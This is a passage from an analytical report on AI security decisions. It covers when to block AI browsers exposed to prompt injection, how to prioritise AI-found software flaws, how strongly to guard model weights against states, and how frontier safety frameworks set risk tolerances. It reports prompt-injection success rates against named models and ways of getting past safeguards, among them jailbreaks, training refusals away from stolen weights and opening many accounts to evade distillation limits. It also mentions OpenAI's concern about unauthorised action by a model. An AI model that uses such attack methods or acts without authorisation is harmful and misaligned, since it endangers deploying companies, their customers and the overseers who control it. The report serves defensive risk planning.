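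Many companies have probably accepted the risk without deciding to, which Quinn and colleagues would call passive acceptance. "Most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them", Fogel said in June.

### When does blocking pay?

Suppose an AI browser with full access would save a company $600,000 a year, and a serious incident would cost it $20 million. All the figures for this company are invented. If its only choices are full access and a complete block, blocking pays when the expected loss exceeds the benefit:

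break-even probability = yearly benefit ÷ loss from an incident = $600,000 ÷ $20 million = 3% a year

Now suppose the company can limit the agent's permissions. The benefit falls to $400,000 because the controls cost money and the agent can do fewer tasks. The probability of a serious incident falls to a quarter of what it was, and the loss to $8 million, because a deceived agent can reach less. The table shows the average yearly result, and its first column gives the probability of an incident under full access.

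| Yearly probability | Full access | Limited permissions | Block | Best on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $500,000 | $390,000 | $0 | Full access |
| 2% | $200,000 | $360,000 | $0 | Limited permissions |
| 5% | −$400,000 | $300,000 | $0 | Limited permissions |
| 25% | −$4,400,000 | −$100,000 | $0 | Block |

Full access is best when the probability of a loss is below about 1.1%, limited permissions are best from about 1.1% to 20%, and blocking is best above 20%. If permissions couldn't be limited, blocking would be best above 3%. The 20% threshold depends heavily on how well the limits work. If they only halved the probability and left the loss at $20 million, blocking would be best above 4%.

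Secret use weakens the case for a ban. If a fifth of the use continued on personal devices, at twice the risk because nobody monitors it, the company would keep $120,000 of the benefit but still face 40% of the original probability of an incident. A ban would then be better than full access only if the original probability were above 4%, and limited permissions would be better than a ban at every probability. Some employees would evade the limits too, so the actual advantage of limited permissions over a ban would be smaller.

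The choice of model can matter as much as the policy. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants in a public competition made 272,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 models. Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built on this competition. It found that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2% chance of success against Opus 5 and 20% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on this benchmark. If the invented company faced 15 such attacks a year, and any success caused a serious incident, limited permissions would be worth $360,000 a year with Opus 5 and nothing with Sol.

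Two companies can agree on all these numbers and still choose differently. At a probability of 1%, full access is worth $400,000 a year and limited permissions $380,000. A company with $500 million in reserve can choose full access for the extra $20,000. A company with $10 million would go bankrupt after a $20 million loss but survive one of $8 million. Choosing limited permissions would give up $20,000 a year but avoid a 1% yearly chance of bankruptcy, which would add up to almost 10% over a decade. If the company had only $5 million, even limited permissions would leave a 0.25% yearly chance of bankruptcy, and its owners might reasonably prefer to block.

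### Who gains and who pays

Neither the sales department nor the security chief should decide alone how much access an agent gets, because the people who gain from an agent often don't bear the loss. A sales department that keeps the $600,000 and pays nothing after an incident will want full access whatever the probability of an incident, while a security chief who gets blamed for incidents and no credit for saved time will want to block the agent regardless.

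A company could charge the expected loss to the department's budget. At a 2% probability, the department would pay $400,000 a year for full access or $40,000 for limited permissions. The department would decide which limits to accept. But no department can cover a loss that would bankrupt the company, so senior leaders, not the department, have to limit that risk.

In practice, the decision may fall to the individual user. OpenAI advises users to log in only where a task requires it, to give the agent narrow tasks, and to review its requests for confirmation before it makes a purchase or sends an email. This is good advice, but a junior employee who approves a request in a hurry accepts a risk on the employer's behalf. Customers whose data the agent can read may also bear part of the loss, usually without having been consulted.

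### What would change their minds?

The strongest evidence against a block would be a year of closely monitored use at similar companies, with many attempted attacks and few serious incidents. A vendor's agreement to pay for losses from prompt injection would also be persuasive, because the vendor would lose money if its test results were wrong. A year without reported incidents would be much weaker evidence if nobody was monitoring. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them.

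The best test of limited permissions is to replace the model with a person who obeys every malicious instruction, and see how much damage that person can do with the agent's tools. The result then doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. If the damage is still intolerable, the company should remove more permissions or block the agent. If the limits eliminate most of the time the agent saves, the company has less reason to prefer them to a block.

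The productivity argument for accepting the risk depends on how much time agents save. A company could measure this by giving agents to some randomly chosen teams first and comparing their results with those of other teams, including the time spent correcting mistakes. It could also test the claim that bans lead staff to use AI browsers secretly, by blocking the browsers in some offices and asking staff anonymously what they use. If secret use stayed rare, that argument against bans would be much weaker. Even with this evidence, a company with $5 million in reserve would have to judge for itself whether a 0.25% yearly chance of ruin is too high.

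## More AI-found software flaws than teams can fix

AI also finds flaws in ordinary software, now faster than people repair them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 new records of software flaws (CVEs) for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total for all of 2025 (48,150). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Part of the growth comes from the CVE programme letting more organisations issue records, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

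Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, exceeding its previous record for an entire year, 1,261 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, up from about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft knew of only one flaw in each month's batch that attackers were already using.

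These totals overstate the work, because Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, which a company either installs or doesn't. But many companies can't keep up with even the most urgent fixes. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used, and Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they detected (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied (Tenable, 2026, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*).

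VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. A team that knew in advance which flaws those were could postpone fixing about 98 of every 100.

### 217 fixed, 4,866 waiting

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to the model so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic itself reports some flaws to open-source maintainers and keeps a public ledger of them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck audited the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

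On November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them, of which 5,276 remained after duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), maintainers had fixed 217 of these and had received reports of another 4,866, while Anthropic had yet to report the other 193. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

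The true number of fixes is probably higher. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Anthropic also updates the ledger in infrequent batches. By the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company had confirmed 629 patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities, or 12%, which still left most of the flaws unpatched.

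Checking reports takes time even when there is nothing to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided. Anthropic also had a backlog in October, when its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

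### Three ways to order the queue

The simplest method is to start with flaws that attackers have already used. CISA has kept a catalogue of these since 2021, when it also began setting deadlines for federal agencies to patch them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The catalogue doesn't rely on forecasts, but it lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked, and it misses many. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

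The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit each recorded flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, publishes the estimates daily. They come from a statistical model trained on past attacks, which uses information such as the vendor, the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public. Public exploit code is becoming a less reliable signal. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that when VulnCheck's researchers reject a supposed exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub, the most common reason is that it contains no exploit code, and that many of these pages are AI-written placeholders.

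EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw against anyone. It doesn't account for whether a particular company runs the software or how much an attack would harm that company.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, does account for the consequences. In the version for organisations that run software, the team assesses whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the system, whether they can automate the attack, and how badly a successful attack would affect people's safety and the organisation's work. The answers lead to one of four outcomes: defer the fix, schedule it for normal maintenance, do it sooner ("out-of-cycle"), or do it immediately.

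Suppose a hospital has three flaws to fix:

- Attackers elsewhere have used a flaw in its meeting-room displays, which nobody can reach from the internet. The worst they could do is change some bookings.
- Its public website has a flaw that attackers will probably use soon. An attack could take the site down for a day.
- Its medicine cabinets, which the supplier maintains over the internet, have a flaw with public exploit code. Few hospitals use this model, so few attackers are interested, but an attack could leave wards without drugs.

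An organisation can adapt its SSVC tree, so the outcomes below are for this invented hospital's version.

| Flaw | CISA's catalogue | EPSS | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room displays | Listed (1st) | 30% (2nd) | Scheduled (3rd) |
| Public website | Not listed (joint 2nd) | 70% (1st) | Out-of-cycle (2nd) |
| Medicine cabinets | Not listed (joint 2nd) | 2% (3rd) | Immediate (1st) |

Each method puts a different flaw first. The hospital should probably start with the cabinets, and expected loss supports this. If an attack on the cabinets would cost $10 million, one on the website $50,000 and one on the displays $1,000, multiplying by the EPSS scores gives $200,000, $35,000 and $300. These are overestimates, because a 70% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw on some website might mean only a 1% chance that they will exploit it on this hospital's. The overestimate is probably smaller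 for the cabinets, because attackers have fewer other hospitals to choose from than other websites.

SSVC takes more work, however, because someone has to know what each system does and who would suffer if it failed. A program can check the catalogue and EPSS in seconds. Assessing the consequences also takes judgement, so two teams might well disagree, as raters do with CVSS.

In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to use a method between the catalogue and SSVC. It has four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists the deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. Agencies get 3 days if the system is exposed and attackers have already used the flaw and can either automate the attack or take full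 control. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by December 7.

The four criteria don't include what the system is used for. If exploiting the website and cabinet flaws were equally easy to automate and gave attackers equal control, an agency would have the same deadline to fix both.

### Do past attack rates still apply?

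EPSS and the 1.4% share both rely on how attackers behaved in the past. Since April, practitioners have disagreed about whether past behavior is still a good guide.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) says "the predictive window has collapsed". It counted 146 serious new flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Writing for Google, deSouza (2026) says in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that AI will eventually make software harder to attack, but the transition creates a "critical window of risk".

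The main reason to expect faster attacks is that a fix reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the software before and after the update to find what changed, then write an attack that works on anyone who hasn't installed it. This used to take a skilled person, but a model can now do much of the work, and Google's researchers think attackers may now use AI more for this than for finding unknown flaws. Early this year, an AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The case shows that attacks can quickly follow disclosure, but it doesn't show that the attackers needed AI.

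Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix high- and critical-severity flaws before the company publishes them, for reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic argues that the 90-day period was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and that this no longer holds. VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger unintentionally supports this argument. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, which Garrity attributes to other people finding and fixing the flaws first.

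Garrity nevertheless considers the danger from AI-assisted discovery overhyped. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI by mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This is decent evidence that AI-found flaws aren't unusually dangerous. But it doesn't measure whether attackers who use AI are faster, because they can also use it to exploit flaws that people found.

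### How soon do attacks begin?

Four measurements differ widely. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports Rapid7's figure. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses data on attacks against the company's network of servers. Garrity uses the earliest evidence of exploitation that VulnCheck could find, and Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) uses the catalogue's records.

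| Source | Flaws measured | Time from publication or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | Rapid7's exploited flaws | 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
| Garrity | 495 flaws first known as exploited in early 2026 | 23% by the day of publication; median 80 days |
| Heaton | 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue | 23% within a week; median 272 days |

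Heaton's median is probably too long. CISA began the catalogue in 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 counts as taking at least six years even if attackers used it the same week. In most cases, VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation before CISA did, sometimes years earlier.

CrowdSec's figures are probably biased in the other direction, toward short delays. CrowdSec distributes detection rules as new flaws appear, so it is likely to catch early attacks on new flaws better than late attacks on old ones. Any study of recent flaws will also find mostly short delays, because the later attacks haven't happened yet.

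A team with a new flaw needs a different number, the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next few weeks. Garrity comes closest to providing this. He reports that attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, close to his figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). His other numbers imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in those six months, so the chance was roughly 0.6%. If AI had made attackers much faster in general, the count should have risen.

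However, less than three months of that period came after the Mythos Preview announcement, and few attackers are likely to have had a comparable model by then. Exploitation also shows signs of accelerating. The median delay in Garrity's data fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, and Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, a yearly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025, when it counted 127.

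The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the share stays at 1.4%. The share is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period, divided by the number published in that period. If it held through mid-November, the year's total would be about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from 884 in 2025. The share may not hold, since it has roughly halved from 2.7% in late 2023.

Even if attacks have sped up, the old methods may still rank flaws correctly. If AI doubled the chance of attack for every flaw, the EPSS ranking would stay the same and only the deadlines would need to change. The ranking would be wrong if AI made attackers choose different flaws, such as ones that used to take too much skill to exploit. So far, nobody has shown much evidence that this is happening.

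### When is it worth skipping the tests?

Companies test patches before installing them because an update can break the systems it is meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The incident shows the risk of updating every machine at once, though the update wasn't a fix for a vulnerability.

Suppose a company normally tests patches for a month. Installing one untested has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000, so skipping the tests costs $1,000 on average. A successful attack would cost $1 million. Skipping the tests saves money on average if the chance of such an attack during that month is above 0.1%.

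An average new flaw has about a 0.6% chance of being exploited anywhere in its first month. If the chance for this company is a tenth of that, 0.06%, it should test patches before installing them. If AI doubled the chance to 0.12%, it should install every patch immediately. For a flaw that attackers are already using on systems like the company's, the chance might be 5%, and the company should patch quickly whichever side is right about AI.

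The dispute therefore matters most for the large majority of flaws, which nobody has exploited yet. In its directive, CISA tells agencies to act quickly on a few flaws and defer action on lower-risk ones, which seems right on the current evidence. The directive may need shorter deadlines if Google's count keeps rising.

The companies in this dispute also have products to sell. VulnCheck sells data for choosing which flaws to fix first, Rapid7 sells tools for detecting and responding to attacks, and Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws.

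### Checking the forecasts

Practitioners can check forecasts about software flaws against what happened, as Zero Day Clock does for severity ratings. Attackers used 270 of every 10,000 flaws rated Critical within 90 days of publication, compared with 92 of every 10,000 rated High, so severity helps predict attacks. But a team that fixed only Critical flaws would miss 61% of the flaws that attackers used, because far more flaws are rated below Critical.

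The same approach could settle much of the disagreement about AI. Someone could take 1,000 flaws that EPSS, before April, gave a 5% chance of being exploited, and count how many attackers used in the following 30 days. If the forecast was good, the count would be about 50. They could then repeat the test for each later month, using the same version of EPSS. If the count rose to 100 as strong AI models spread, past rates would be out of date, but if it stayed near 50, the old methods would still work. The count would miss undetected attacks. Zero Day Clock's decoy data, for example, include only 2% of the catalogue's operating-system flaws and none from Apple.

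Some flaws in AI products can go through the same test. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in products such as tools for building AI agents. Attackers used two in Langflow to steal login credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software. These are mostly ordinary bugs with CVE numbers and publication dates.

There is little comparable data on attacks against the models themselves, because few prompt injections reach the public databases and their success rates can change with each model update. Laboratory tests like Anthropic's browser scenarios measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, but companies also need to know how often attackers will try. Two practitioners who disagree about software flaws could each assign probabilities to the same 500 flaws and check a month later who was closer, but no such list exists for prompt injection.

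## How strongly to protect model weights against states

Practitioners who worry about states stealing model weights have almost no cases to learn from. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counted one known leak of a leading model, arguably two, and no state is known to have been behind either. Some practitioners still want to put this threat first, ahead of prompt injection and unpatched software. Others agree that a theft would be serious but think the money needed to prevent it would do more good elsewhere.

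### What a thief would gain

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that expense. They need only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights.

A state could use a stolen model for hacking, for weapons research or to help its own AI companies catch up. The developer's filters and monitoring wouldn't apply to the stolen copy, so preventing this misuse depends on protecting the weights.

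Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so big. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, and hardware limits the server's outgoing connection to 100 kilobytes a second. The server could still send about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) every second, but copying out the weights would take nearly eight months. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so a developer also needs guards and trustworthy staff.

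### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover. The experts estimated how feasible each one was, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class. It generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters.

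| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
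| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection that probably needs help from national security agencies |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how badly a state wants the weights. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but they attempt few SL5 operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed set of requirements, describes SL5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

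The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. They disagreed most about attacks that pick up signals leaking from equipment, and about how readily states can draw on large stocks of unknown software flaws. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an outside expert could know the published record thoroughly and still underestimate the threat.

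AI may also be making the lower levels inadequate against the attackers they are meant to stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported in September that its Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That took rare skills in 2024. A criminal group with a comparable model might get past SL3, although defenders can use such models too.

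### Where the developers stand in 2026

Anthropic has published the most about its plans and changed them the most. Its main set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), took effect in May 2025. The planned security controls for ASL-3 included making access to weights temporary, requiring more than one person to authorise that access, and using fake weights to lure intruders.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders, but now excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why. The main danger at that level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on every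 question than from a theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway.

That reasoning works for a state that steals a model and keeps it private. It is less convincing if the thief posts the weights online, because Anthropic can block a jailbreak but can't recall copies of the weights. RAND's experts generally considered insiders a significant source of risk.

The larger change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It noted that RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible" and argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The current policy recommends security roughly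 at SL4 once models can stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

Anthropic's October 19 roadmap has the more modest goal of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The company has also built prototypes of a research environment cut off from outside networks, mainly to find out how much the isolation would reduce productivity. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Yet it thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models for which it recommends SL4 may arrive before it finishes the list of improvements.

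Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) ties its recommendations more directly to RAND's levels. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The framework recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Google can still accept less security than recommended if it judges that level adequate, for example because other developers apply the same level to similar models.

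For models that could help with cyberattacks, Google goes no higher than security level 2+, although it accepts that states might want such a model. It expects defenders to adapt if one leaks, and thinks stronger security would harm innovation too much.

OpenAI responded to a model of this kind without naming a level. In August, it announced stronger protection and encryption for weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that it encrypted the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) and tightened access to them. But OpenAI said its safeguards for Astra had to cover two routes to severe harm, misuse by customers and unauthorised action by the model, and didn't include theft. The security section of OpenAI's *Frontier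 Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people and staff screening, but doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop.

None of the three policies gives the RAND level that the company meets today. Some secrecy is reasonable because a precise answer would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a strong defence from a weak one. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. Any developer that allows this does not meet even SL2.

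### The case for putting it first

A company can recover from most security failures, but it can't take back a stolen model, and the thief can keep improving it. If the chance of theft is uncertain and the loss is permanent, it makes sense to spend more on prevention than the average loss alone would justify.

If a state used the weights to attack power grids or design weapons, the harm would go far beyond the developer's lost sales and could reach people who have never heard of the company. Several people who wrote the 2024 RAND report have called for a national sprint to SL5 in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank. Dan Lahav of Irregular, who co-wrote the report, has a commercial interest in stronger security.

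The best argument for starting now to protect weights against states may be how long the work takes. Developers can fix a badly configured server in an afternoon, but secure hardware has to be designed, tested and manufactured, and vetting staff for access to state secrets can take many months. If reaching SL5 takes three years, and in two years a model will be valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority, a developer that starts now will be exposed for one year. If it waits a year for better evidence, it will be exposed for two. Practitioners can accept this argument without believing that theft is likely today.

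Waiting also might not give developers better evidence. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer might find out years later or never.

### Reasons to rank it lower

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief its capabilities sooner, but perhaps not much sooner, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. If a free model will match the stolen one in six months, the thief gains six months. Google similarly argues that stronger security brings limited benefit if comparable public models have weaker protection. But six months could matter a great deal if the stolen model speeds up AI research, because the thief could use that time to build a better model.

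States and rival companies can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, they send the model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. RAND lists distillation as an attack and recommends limiting how many answers one set of login details can obtain. An attacker can get around this limit by opening more accounts. If each account gets a million tokens a day, 5,000 accounts get five billion a day.

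Distillation isn't a full substitute for theft, however. The distiller needs a decent model to start from and the computers to train it, and the result is usually worse than the original. Distillation also mostly copies what appears in the strong model's answers. If a developer's filters block answers about biological weapons, a distiller won't collect many, while a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. Distillation therefore weakens the commercial case for guarding weights more than it weakens the case based on dangerous abilities.

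According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the methods that make models better. A state with those methods and enough chips could train its own model, even if the developer had protected its weights well.

Strict security also slows research, including research on making AI safe. Scientists who have to enter an isolated building, leave their phones outside and ask two colleagues for permission will run fewer experiments. Developers have an interest in exaggerating this slowdown. It is likely to be large under full isolation, but it should be small for the early steps. RAND points out that most people who use the weights in their work don't need to be able to read all of them, so a developer can give them access through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

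Some practitioners who secure deployed AI worry instead that guarding laboratories will displace work on weaknesses in the models themselves. Protecting the weights of a bank's assistant does not stop it from obeying instructions in a stranger's email. Prompt injection and poisoned training data exploit the way models process text and learn, so fixing them takes different skills from keeping spies out of a data centre. These practitioners also fear that governments will treat AI as a strategic asset and demand secrecy or special access. In the 1990s, US officials wanted special access to encrypted messages, which would have created weaknesses that criminals could also exploit.

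Most of the money spent on protecting weights isn't taken from work on securing deployed assistants, since a developer that cancelled a secure data centre wouldn't spend the savings on protecting a bank's assistant. But public funding, skilled researchers and politicians' attention are limited, so it is reasonable to worry that protecting weights will divert them. The two kinds of work also overlap. RAND lists prompts that make a system run an attacker's code among the ways to steal weights. As developers give their own AI agents access to internal systems, an agent that can be fooled by an outsider's text gives attackers a way into those systems.

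In Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, Adam Shostack, a threat modeling specialist, notes that much academic research on language model security has been about model theft. He calls this "a priority threat to those creating models" but perhaps less important than models that help people plan mass shootings. He wants people who set priorities to ask who would be hurt. A company that rents its model from a developer can leave theft out of its own risk register, because the developer bears most of the direct loss. But a stolen model without refusals could also help someone plan a shooting.

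### How much would a developer spend on its own?

Shostack's question about who gets hurt also affects how much a developer will spend. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much a company should invest in protecting information. In the Gordon–Loeb model, the company chooses the amount that minimises

total cost = chance of a breach after the investment × loss from a breach + investment

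Each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before. The company should therefore stop when the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by only one dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best investment is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without that investment.

The 37% comes from curves on which each extra dollar of spending cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Suppose every $100 million spent divides the chance of a breach by e (2.718), and call the expected loss without investment X. The best investment is then $100 million × ln(X ÷ $100 million). As a share of X, this is largest when X is $272 million and the investment is $100 million, which gives 37%. The share is lower when X is smaller because there is less to protect, and lower when X is larger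 because the first few hundred million dollars remove most of the risk, after which further spending would cost more than the loss it prevents.

Now suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a developer faces a 10% yearly chance that a state will steal its weights. A theft would cost the developer $4 billion and everyone else $32 billion. Spending z million dollars a year on security would reduce the chance to 10% ÷ (1 + z/100), so the first $100 million would halve it. This formula belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves.

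| Yearly spending | Chance of theft | Developer's expected loss | Others' expected loss | Total, including spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $400 million | $3,200 million | $3,600 million |
| $100 million (best for the developer) | 5% | $200 million | $1,600 million | $1,900 million |
| $500 million (best for everyone together) | 1.7% | $67 million | $533 million | $1,100 million |

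A developer that counts only its own losses stops spending at $100 million, where another dollar would save it about $1 and other people about $8. Spending $500 million instead would reduce the combined cost by $800 million but leave the developer $267 million worse off. Even a curve more favourable to investment wouldn't bring the developer's spending up to $500 million, because 37% of its own expected loss is only $147 million.

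The answer also depends on the starting chance, which RAND's experts disagreed about. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the developer's expected loss would be $40 million, and the first dollar of security would save it only 40 cents. The developer would do best to spend nothing beyond what it already does, while the best amount for everyone together would be about $90 million. Two security chiefs using the same formula could therefore recommend that the developer spend an extra $100 million or nothing extra, depending on whether they assume a starting chance of 10% or 1%.

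### Why state attackers strain the model

Gordon and Loeb assumed a company that cares only about average results, makes a single decision, and knows the likelihood of an attack and the resulting loss. They also assumed defences don't affect the likelihood of an attack. They didn't intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, and a state's theft of a frontier AI model could involve both.

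The smooth curve is probably the least realistic part. Against a determined state, a partial defence may achieve almost nothing, because the attacker uses whichever route is still open. Suppose an isolated facility costs $300 million a year and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 1%, but anything cheaper has no effect. The facility would save the developer $360 million a year in expected losses, so the developer should spend the $300 million. That is 75% of its original expected loss, twice the supposed maximum. If the facility cost $400 million, the developer's best choice would be to spend nothing.

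The benefit of one developer's security spending also depends on what other developers do. If three developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 5% yearly chance of having its weights stolen, at least one theft happens in 14.3% of years. If one developer spends the extra $400 million and cuts its own chance to 1.7%, the figure falls only to 11.3%. If all three do, it falls to 4.9%. One developer's spending would help even less if the state targeted the other two instead. This supports Google's claim that its recommended levels will have limited social value unless the whole field applies them, but it also gives each developer an excuse to wait for the others.

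A government could pay for part of the security or require every developer to reach the same level. Fines and lawsuits would work less well against the largest losses, because a developer can't pay out more than it owns. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures companies can't justify commercially, government sharing of classified threat intelligence, and staff vetting adapted to AI. Effective deterrence, which their panel rated even above secure hardware for weights, would lower the starting chance for all three developers in the example at once, which none of them could do by spending more on its own security.

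## How much risk frontier developers say they will accept

Most rules in frontier developers' safety policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, call for a certain kind of protection once a model has a certain capability. For example, Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection for a model's weights once the model can automate AI research. The rules seldom specify how much risk may remain once the protection is in place.

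### Capability thresholds and risk tolerances

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended company network without human help. A risk tolerance is the size and probability of harm a developer will accept, such as at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion.

Suppose two models can break into that network. Ten vetted employees use one of them in a locked laboratory, and anyone can download the other. Both have crossed the same threshold, but the downloadable model is far more dangerous. A developer can therefore use a threshold to decide when to start adding protection, but needs a risk tolerance and an estimate of the remaining risk to decide when it has added enough.

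Developers have a good reason to prefer thresholds because they can test whether a model meets them. A team can find out in a few days whether a model breaks into a practice network, but nobody can observe a yearly probability of catastrophe.

### Twelve frameworks, no stated probability

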